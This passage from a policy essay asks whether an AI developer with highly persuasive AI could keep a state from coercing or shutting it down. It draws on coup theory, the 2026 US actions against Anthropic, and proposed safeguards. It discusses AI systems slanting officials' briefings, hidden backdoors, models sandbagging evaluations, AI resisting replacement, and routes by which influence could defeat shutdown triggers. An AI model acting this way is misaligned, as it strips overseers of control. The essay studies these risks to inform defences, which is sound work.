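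Singh's theory also explains why plotters try to seize the radio station. A broadcast reaches every officer, and each knows that the others have heard it. Its most important message is that the coup has already succeeded. According to a review in Australian Outlook, Singh calls this "making a fact", because officers who believe the claim will join the plotters and so make it true.

A small group can defeat a larger one that doesn't act together. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson says that plotters with a tenth of an army could prevail even if all the other soldiers disliked them, as long as those soldiers did not know that their comrades felt the same. Any soldier who asked around would risk punishment. Similarly, he says that 10 percent of the AI systems in a machine army would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other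 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Objections to Singh's account

Orbach, a historian, thinks Singh is right about coordination but wrong to dismiss ideology. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Both sides nevertheless assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. When the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the plotters' supporters deserted them. Expectations mattered that day, but they depended on what people knew about ordinary soldiers' beliefs. Orbach also objects that Singh's sample starts in 1950 for no good reason and that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country.

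The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises the possibility that plotters can send a convincing message only because the government is already unpopular. The review also disputes one of Singh's examples, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana. Singh says the plotters nearly succeeded by confusing the senior commanders. But the attempt collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than the message.

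These objections apply more strongly to a lawful shutdown than to a coup. An officer woken by gunfire during a coup has few ways to find out who is in charge. A marshal with a signed court order has much less need to guess, because he knows that other officials will treat the order as valid. Coordination is a bigger problem earlier, when several agencies might act against a developer but no law requires any of them to go first, and each can see what happens to one that does.

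### When more sources help

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, by the economist Chris Edmond (2013), presents a mathematical model in which a regime falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. The citizens don't know exactly how strong the regime is, and each relies on imperfect reports, or *signals*. The regime can spend resources to distort these signals so that it looks stronger than it is.

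Edmond finds that better information can make such a regime easier or harder to overthrow, depending on whether citizens get more reports or clearer ones. If the number of reports stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. One explanation is that people rely heavily on a source they consider precise, so distorting it has a large effect. If the number of reports increases, and the effort needed to distort them increases too, the regime usually becomes easier to overthrow. The exception is a regime with strong economies of scale in controlling information, which can distort a thousand reports with little more effort than ten.

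Here the developer corresponds to the regime and the officials to the citizens. The developer wants officials to believe that it is too strong or too useful to stop, so that each expects the others to give up. Giving every agency the same excellent AI briefing could help the developer if it could bias the briefing. Giving them many separate sources would normally hurt it, because it would have to influence each one, much as Montesinos had to pay for one television channel after another. But if the agencies' separate reports all came from the same model, AI might create the economies of scale that Edmond treats as an exception.

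This is a theoretical result about uprisings, and nobody has tested it on officials. It also concerns beliefs about strength, whereas an official who is convinced that a training run is dangerous may act even if she expects to act alone.

### How expectations can favor the state

Officials who side with the likely winner will side with the state if they expect it to win. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet leaders tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev with the support of the top military officers. According to Singh, as reported by Orbach, the plotters had far more force than the Russian leader Boris Yeltsin and his supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public, partly with false information, that the plotters were feeble old generals whose troops were abandoning them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off their attack on the parliament,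 and the coup collapsed shortly afterward.

Japan's emperor achieved something similar in February 1936 with the authority of his office. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers had occupied much of central Tokyo. On the first day the army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. When the emperor explicitly ordered the army to put the rebellion down, no important officer could keep supporting it, and the rebels' soldiers began to desert. A president who publicly orders a shutdown has far less authority than an emperor regarded as divine, but every agency would still learn from her order what the others had been told to do.

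The failed coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 shows how hard it has become to control expectations. Soldiers seized the state broadcaster, as Singh's theory suggests they should. But President Erdogan was still free and used an aide's iPhone to speak to the country. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. *How do Military Coups Fail?* (Hughes, 2016) describes police, loyal army units and civilian volunteers rallying to the government on a night when at least 290 people died.

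Orbach takes this as evidence that one broadcast can no longer make a coup look finished. Singh drew a different lesson in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, where he said that plotters also have to shut down the stations they aren't using. They can both be right, since a coup may require silencing every channel, and that may be nearly impossible in a country full of smartphones. A developer that wanted officials to think resistance was hopeless would face the same difficulty, unless most of what those officials read passed through its own systems.

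The state can also lose this advantage if its first attempt is weak. After South Korea's presidential guard blocked the first attempt to arrest Yoon, observers could have concluded that the warrant was unenforceable. A government with no time to try again would have been unable to correct that impression.

A report of covert influence could make officials more or less confident that their colleagues will act against the developer. If one prosecutor announces that a developer tried to bribe her, hesitant colleagues may see that others are resisting and go ahead. But they may also wonder who accepted a bribe. The Soviet plotters gave up because they distrusted their own troops, and a government might hesitate in the same way if it believed a developer had bought a third of its prosecutors, even if the developer had bought none.

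## What happened when the United States used its powers on Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and the military's contractors. Trump announced the measure publicly, so every agency learned at once that the others had the same order. In June the government acted against the company again, and its Fable 5 and Mythos models went offline. Neither measure shut Anthropic down, but they are the best examples so far of a state using its powers on a leading AI developer.

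### A deadline and two threats

Judge Rita Lin recounts the first dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By her account, the government liked Claude before the dispute, and American defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always forbade the department to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

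In the fall of 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous weapons reliably and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department by email, and the emails stayed polite even as the argument reached the press.

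Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, and would keep it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

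Lin later noted that these threats were inconsistent, because excluding the company treats it as a danger, while using the Defense Production Act treats it as indispensable. The government would also need Anthropic's researchers to cooperate if it used the Act for long, but not if it excluded the company.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

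Eight agencies besides Hegseth's ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. Many contractors quickly looked for ways to stop relying on Claude, more than a hundred business customers sent Anthropic worried inquiries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to order this boycott. Contractors had already begun to comply, perhaps because, as Lin observed, the department could quietly stop hiring companies that ignored the order.

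### A designation written in two working days

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. The law Hegseth cited, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and tell Congress which milder measures he considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, in four pages, on the first working day after Hegseth's post, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

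Two other officials signed a joint recommendation, so the decision seems to have depended on about five people, including Trump. When so few people decide, refusal by lower-ranking officials is less likely to stop a measure. Each safeguard the department skipped would have given someone else a chance to object, whether out of honest doubt or because somebody had influenced them. But skipping the safeguards also gave a judge good reasons to overturn the designation.

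Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the two posts. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the statute covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become a saboteur by arguing openly and stubbornly about contract terms. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy AI elsewhere.

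Although 27 days is a short delay for a court, it is a long time for a frightened customer to wait. Anthropic feared that the full restrictions would eliminate half to all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The court's intervention largely prevented this. In November, Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays an interview Michael gave to CNBC.

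### Two laws, two courts and opposite rulings

Anthropic still carried the label after Lin's ruling because the department had also designated it under another law, section 4713 of title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that section go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases at the same time.

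| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Judge suspended it on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction, with no further action by mid-October | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

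In April, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In March alone, outsiders had submitted a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The judges accepted the briefs but refused to suspend the designation.

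The September majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they thought Anthropic's intentions might well be noble, but read the other statute as applying to a supplier's conduct whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

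The Washington ruling matters more for contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as binding and to check their defense work for any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's models. Agencies outside the department can still buy Claude. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

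The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once". Anthropic got one designation overturned, but the measures were independent, so the department could still exclude it under the other law.

### What a developer can do to a model it has handed over

The department's stated fear resembles premise 2, because a developer that secretly shaped its model's behavior could also shape what officials learn from the model. In his assessment, Michael called Claude a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He then told the court that Anthropic's leaders might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation.

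Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. The company cannot see what the department types into Claude. Once the department or its contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down, and a new version must go through security tests before anyone uses it. The government dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

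Lin saw no basis for this suspicion, and pointed out that many software suppliers could do the same. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the suspicion was reasonable, relying partly on past cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. One such case also came up in Lin's court. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

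These technical details limit what a developer could do through such a model. If officials used an installed copy of Claude to decide whether to act against Anthropic next week, the company could not slant the answers in response to that threat. It would need to have trained the bias in beforehand, kept it hidden through testing and made it general enough to cover measures nobody had yet proposed. A commercial service that the developer runs on its own computers gives no such protection, because the developer can change it at any time.

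The judges' uncertainty about AI also worked against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both took this as a reason to defer to Hegseth. Judges who doubt that they understand a model may leave the decision to the government, which in this case wanted to act, even though doubts about whether a model is dangerous may make officials hold back from coercion.

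### Banning Claude while using it

The military kept using the Anthropic models it had condemned. They supported American operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed, Freedom Bunker reports, citing CNBC. The phase-out period allowed this, but the continued use also shows that a government may be unable to give up a useful system as soon as it decides to.

Anthropic then briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, before letting anyone outside the company use it. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some officials phasing out Anthropic's models in May while others tried to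 give agencies more access to them. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but Lin's order describes the same contradiction.

The White House needed Mythos but still opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security concerns and said Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. If officials believed what they said about computing power, the government's need for the model had become a reason to control who else could have it.

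Trump later told Axios that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security, but Michael disagreed. In early September he wrote that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He repeated this on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out only war, supply-chain work and uses that Anthropic prohibits. A company that wins over the president, by whatever means, may therefore still face opposition from a government department.

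### Ninety minutes in June

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports, from unnamed sources, that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos. Fable is the public version of Mythos, with *guardrails*, built-in limits meant to keep users from its most dangerous abilities. Amazon had told officials about a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past those limits, that could expose Fable's cyberattack skills.

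Amazon brought its concern to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks were planning to use it. Gold reports for CNN, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the Commerce Department then issued the export controls that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Neither account names the person who made the decision.

Export controls restrict what foreigners can receive, but in this case Americans lost access to the models too. One possible explanation is that American law can treat giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. A company with 90 minutes to comply may have no reliable way to tell which of its users are foreign, so it may find it safest to cut off all of them.

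Anthropic's own employees carried out the last step, so nobody had to send marshals or call a utility. The company complied even though it called the government's action overblown and not grounded in technical facts. Gold adds that the government and the company "eventually resolved" the matter and that the models were widely available again by the time of the article, about a week after Lin's August ruling. The terms of the settlement are unclear. Anthropic may have repaired the flaw, accepted new conditions or convinced officials that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

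Anthropic could not have kept the jailbreak from American officials, because Amazon also knew about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells it computing power, but it also offers its own AI models. Even a close business partner may therefore inform a government about a developer's problems independently of the developer. Australia, by contrast, learned about the breach of its Medicare portal only because OpenAI reported it.

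The same arrangement could mislead a government. If Anthropic was right that the danger was exaggerated, officials removed two products because someone with access to a cabinet secretary gave a poor account of it. They had little time to get a second opinion. Arguments about AI influence usually concern a developer preventing coercion against itself, but a developer with a very persuasive AI could also try to turn the state's powers on its competitors. The June action suggests that one convincing report to a receptive official might be enough.

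The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models before their release, had technical staff who could have checked such a report. The center has about 30 employees and an annual budget of less than $15 million. Gold reports that in May the White House made it delete an announcement about new agreements with developers, and later told it to step back from public communication and from meetings with other agencies. It is not publicly known whether its staff examined the jailbreak. Sidelining them would have made the decision faster but left officials more dependent on what the companies told them.

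### Speed, leniency and the four premises

Someone who doubts that AI could protect a developer can point to how quickly the state acted. Agencies dropped Claude within hours of a social media post, and Anthropic's models went offline after a 90-minute ultimatum. The government's own employees carried out most of the February order, and there was no chain of inspectors, prosecutors and marshals with time to reconsider. On this reading, premise 1 is true but gives the developer little protection, because the state needed so few people.

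The government softened its position quickly. Michael was trying to close a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the White House was discussing Mythos six weeks later, and the June controls did not last. Someone who expects developers to escape control will cite these retreats, but they have visible causes. A court ruled against the government, officials wanted a model that nobody else could supply, and Anthropic had lawyers, lobbyists and newly hired Republicans to argue its case. These causes can explain the retreats without AI influence, but they don't rule it out, because an official who had taken a model's advice might give the same reasons for changing course.

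The leniency also helped Anthropic less than it seemed to. Friendly talks in April did not prevent the ultimatum in June, and Trump's change of heart did not remove the Pentagon's label. By the definition used here, nobody neutralized either measure, because the government used its powers and kept the ability to use them again. Lin's injunction came closest to neutralizing one, but it left the other designation in place.

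Acting through a few people is a strength for the state, but it also makes the state easier to influence. If someone had changed Trump's mind on the afternoon of 27 February, the order to all federal agencies would probably not have gone out. Michael both negotiated with Anthropic and assessed the risk it posed, so anyone who won him over would have affected two judgments that were supposed to be separate.

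Neither episode tests premises 2 and 3 for a developer with superhuman persuasion. The best models of 2026 beat expert human persuaders in short typed conversations, which is a much narrower ability. Anthropic's leaders also had limited reason to try covert influence. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In June, shortly before the takedown, he argued that the government should have the power to block a model when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. A company that feared closure, or an AI system trying to avoid replacement, might behave very differently.

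The evidence is also subject to selection bias, because court records and news reports describe coercion that officials attempted. The most successful influence would keep a measure from being proposed at all, so there would be no order to study and nobody with an obvious reason to complain. The two cases in which the state acted therefore show that AI did not prevent those measures, but they provide very little evidence about how often it could prevent one.

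### The comparison with China

China has been even more abrupt with its technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, officials removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed its shares in New York, and it could not sign up new users again until January 2023. The Chinese government became more lenient too, as economic growth slowed and competition with the United States intensified, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. But that change took years and came from China's leaders, whereas Anthropic obtained an injunction from an independent judge in less than four weeks. A Chinese developer that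 wanted to stop a measure would have fewer people to persuade, but almost no other recourse if it failed to persuade them.

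## How a state can keep its officials able to act

Premise 4 is that the state would not notice and correct the influence on its officials. Governments have long tried to protect officials from lobbyists and bribes, and some of what they learned would help against a developer with a very persuasive AI. But no safeguard has yet had to withstand such a system, so the evidence comes from ordinary corruption, experiments on volunteers and arithmetic.

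### Contacts, recusal and later jobs

When an American agency decides a case after a formal hearing, its officials must put any private approach about the case on the public record. The developer's opponents can then see the approach and answer it. The rule helps against private persuasion and favors, because an official who knows her meetings will become public has a reason to decline the risky ones. However, companies tell regulators less when rivals can read what they say.

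The rule misses influence that doesn't look like a contact. If an official asks her department's AI assistant whether a case is strong, the company under investigation may be the assistant's supplier, but she has not met a lobbyist. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that the US government comprehensively log its use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Investigators could then check whether an assistant described cases against its own supplier differently from cases against other companies. Suppliers often can't check this themselves, because many government contracts forbid them to keep the data. Logging might lead some officials to ask fewer frank questions, or to ask them on their own phones.

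An agency can also limit how much a company may submit, as courts do. This might remove much of AI's advantage over human advocates, but in a technical case a short brief may leave out something important.

Favors require different rules. American law makes an official step aside from a case if she is negotiating for a job with a company that has a stake in it. After she leaves government, she can usually take the job, though the law limits her lobbying of former colleagues. But some procurement officials must wait a year before accepting pay from a contractor whose large contract they handled. The rule on stepping aside doesn't cover an official's unspoken hope of a job, but a similar wait for anyone who decides whether to use coercion against a developer would weaken that hope. If a two-year wait cut an official's chance of an extra million dollars from one in twenty to one in fifty, the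 expected value of that chance would fall from $50,000 to $20,000.

Such a rule makes recruiting harder. An engineer may refuse to spend three years at a regulator if he then has to stay out of his industry for two more, and his absence would badly hurt an agency as small as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Recusal can also take the best-informed official off a case, so it works only if someone competent can replace her.

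### Three officials instead of one

A minister deciding alone is easier to stop than a group, but the group's voting rule matters as much as its size. Suppose three officials share the power to order a shutdown. When a shutdown is justified, an influencer has a 10 percent chance of making each of them hold back. When it is unjustified, each has a 5 percent chance of approving it by mistake. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

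| Rule | Justified shutdown blocked | Unjustified shutdown ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one official can order it | 0.1% | 14% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.01% |

A majority rule keeps the risks of blocking a justified shutdown and allowing an unjustified one small. Under a unanimity rule, the influencer needs only one of the three officials to have doubts in order to block a shutdown. These results depend on the officials judging independently. If they read the same AI summary and always agreed, every rule would block a justified shutdown 10 percent of the time and allow an unjustified one 5 percent of the time, so the two extra officials would reduce neither error. Each official therefore needs her own staff and sources, and should write down her view before she hears the others.

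Governments may skip such arrangements when they are in a hurry, as the Department of War did when Michael wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic himself. A court later overturned that designation, which gives the department a reason to follow the rules next time, but courts can overturn a decision only after it has been made. Assembling a panel also takes longer than reaching one minister, so a state that wanted a panel for emergencies would need to keep its members on call.

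### More than one supplier of AI

In the blocking model, most of the danger came from a single influence that reached every enforcer. If the state cut the chance of such a shared influence from 20 to 2 percent, the total chance that all four measures failed would fall from about 22 percent to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 5 percent. The state could attempt this most directly by buying AI from companies that don't depend on each other and letting officials compare the answers.

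Two suppliers would probably not be enough. Suppose that each supplier's model has a 20 percent chance of being slanted in the developer's favor, and that officials go wrong only if both models are slanted. If the slants are unrelated, the chance that both models are slanted is 4 percent, and the total chance that all four measures are blocked is about 7 percent. But the two models might share a cause of bias, such as similar training data or both companies' dislike of shutdowns. If a shared cause accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points, the chance that both are slanted rises to about 11 percent, and the total chance that all four measures are blocked rises to about 14 percent.

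Independent suppliers also help less if officials are easy to sway individually. If the influencer has a 30 percent chance of swaying each enforcer, cutting the chance of shared influence from 20 to 2 percent lowers the total chance of success only from 58 to 49 percent. The inputs are still invented, so these results can show which safeguards to try first but are weak evidence of how great the danger is.

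Adding a supplier costs money and takes time. The Department of War spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for top-secret work, and a second company might need as long. A state also needs several good suppliers to choose from. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Jason Van Beek (2025) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks the American antitrust authorities to keep a handful of large companies from dominating AI. Even with a choice of suppliers, a ministry may struggle to tell which of two disagreeing models is slanted. Forethought wants tests of whether government AI resists manipulation and avoids flattering its users, but considers current methods inadequate.

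### Other sources of facts

A state can reduce a developer's control over information by requiring reports, sending inspectors and protecting employees who speak up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses reporting requirements. Companies may sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer that kept its best model for its own use might not have to file the risk report, even though that model could be the one officials most need to know about.

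Reporting duties also depend on where the law sets the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident as examples of severe harm. A duty to report only harm on that scale would not have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI's internal incident plan is broader, but the company itself judges which incidents it has to report. Google DeepMind makes a weaker promise in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company "aims" to share relevant information with governments when a model reaches one of the framework's critical thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

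Inspectors can check a company themselves rather than wait for it to send an email. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants full time and limits how long each one stays, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An inspector at an AI developer would have far more to read than one at a power plant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's annual budget would last less than a month at the rate OpenAI says it is spending to search its own records after the Medicare breach. The developer could also try to influence inspectors, as it could other enforcers.

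Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, as OpenAI's did when they told Reuters about the German wiki. Van Beek proposes a confidential reporting platform for the AI industry, with protection against retaliation. Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security to be free to talk to Congress. These protections would also lead to some false accusations and leaks of real secrets, and they would help less as AI replaced the employees who might have spoken up.

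Reports, inspectors and whistleblowers work best together. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of revealing a danger in time, the state would miss the danger 12.5 percent of the time. If the company could hide the same records from all three, the state would miss it closer to 50 percent of the time.

### Measures that take effect unless someone stops them

Most coercion requires somebody to act, so hesitation favors the developer, but it favors the state when a measure takes effect automatically. Van Beek proposes that every advanced AI system have an off-switch that halts it when it behaves dangerously, after which only a person could turn it back on. For the most capable systems he wants a *dead-man's switch*, which stops a system unless someone keeps confirming that it may run. He would also have the chips that run the most sensitive models stop working unless authorized servers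 regularly renewed their license, mainly to keep those models from foreign adversaries.

To keep such chips running, an influencer would have to get officials to renew the license. In the blocking model, an ordinary order that needs five enforcers has a 41 percent chance of failing because at least one holds back. If the chips instead stop unless two officials both renew the license, and the influencer has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each to renew it when they shouldn't, the chance that the chips keep running is only 1 percent. But officials who renew a license every month will soon do it by habit, and the influencer might then need only to avoid alarming them.

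An American budget law shows that automatic measures can take effect even when few people want them. In 2011, Congress scheduled deep spending cuts meant to be unpleasant enough to force a compromise. Lawmakers reached no compromise, and the cuts began in March 2013. Congress softened them several times over the following years. If a shutdown were automatic, attempts at influence could similarly shift from the officials who carry it out to those who can suspend it.

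Persuasion could also target the people who decide whether a trigger has been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must halt further development of a model with certain "critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But an internal group judges whether a model has reached that level, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. A model could also deliberately do badly on the tests. Triggers that require little judgment, such as a missed report or a set amount of computing power, are harder to dispute but are cruder measures of danger.

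False alarms are the main drawback. If a weekly test wrongly triggers a shutdown 0.5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year is about 23 percent (1 − 0.995⁵²). A state could accept that risk for a training run, but probably not for a service that hospitals use.

### How developers treat persuasion as a risk

Developers could also watch for dangerous persuasive ability in their own models. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four major risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes that version's description of the highest risk level for persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such a model would come close to satisfying premise 2.

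OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in April 2025, which Mowshowitz criticized. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says persuasion doesn't meet its criteria, and thinks many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

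Persuading a judge to suspend an order would not directly kill anyone. But OpenAI also keeps a second list of abilities to research, some of which matter because they could weaken the safeguards against other dangers, such as a model's ability to deceive or collude with the systems that oversee it. Persuasion isn't on that list either, although a model that could talk officials out of acting would weaken a safeguard outside the company in much the same way.

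OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures mainly restrain customers, but the argument about coercion concerns the developer itself. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change but quoted a defender who thought persuasion was vaguer than the other risks and hard to test before release.

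OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework lists harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It prefers to monitor models after release, which would reveal little about a model it used only internally, and the framework covers internal models only in some cases. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, was still the foundation of its approach.

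Google DeepMind, by contrast, introduced a critical threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version, the threshold covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in ways likely to add to severe harm. Google DeepMind also calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That may be true of mass propaganda, but society would not have time to adapt if the target were a minister who had one night to stop a training run.

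The threshold also concerns misuse by outsiders. Google DeepMind requires extra safeguards against manipulation before it releases a model, not before it uses one internally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by insiders, but these would not stop an executive from using the company's model to manipulate its regulators, because the executive would already have passed the check and have access.

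### Tests of manipulation, and the European rules

Google DeepMind has also developed a test for manipulation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes, using Gemini 3 Pro as its example. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each participant to an explicitly steered AI, an AI steered less openly, or a comparison group without AI. Afterward they measure attitudes again and observe what participants do (Google DeepMind 2026). They assess both how often the model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. This tests premise 2 better than counting persuasive sentences does, but researchers would need to run it on judges or regulators to know whether the results applied to them.

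Other published tests measure only whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. The research group FAR.AI found in August 2025 that several leading models almost always tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories. Even the most cautious model argued for clearly harmful acts in about a quarter of cases. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which tested models from late 2025, FAR.AI reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for such acts, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including on mass murder. But on conspiracies and undermining human control, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time. These results don't show that anyone would believe the models, but they do suggest that a developer could not count on its model to refuse to argue against oversight.

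The EU's code goes further on persuasion than OpenAI's framework of April 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that companies following the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must reduce each risk until it is acceptable. However, the code is voluntary, and the companies largely assess the risks themselves.

The AI Act also forbids some manipulative practices, whether or not a company has signed the code. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this prohibition applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, but that the threshold is high and partly subjective. A regulator might therefore take months to prove that an AI had manipulated an official, and by then the official's decision could be irreversible.

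### Banning superhuman persuasion

The Future of Life Institute would outlaw AI models capable of superhuman persuasion. Van Beek asks the US government to have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive practices, investigate models that engage in it. He wants Congress to let the FTC penalize companies that develop or deploy such models, and ultimately he wants a ban on them. If a ban worked, officials would never have to resist such a model, which makes the proposal attractive to anyone who doubts the other safeguards.

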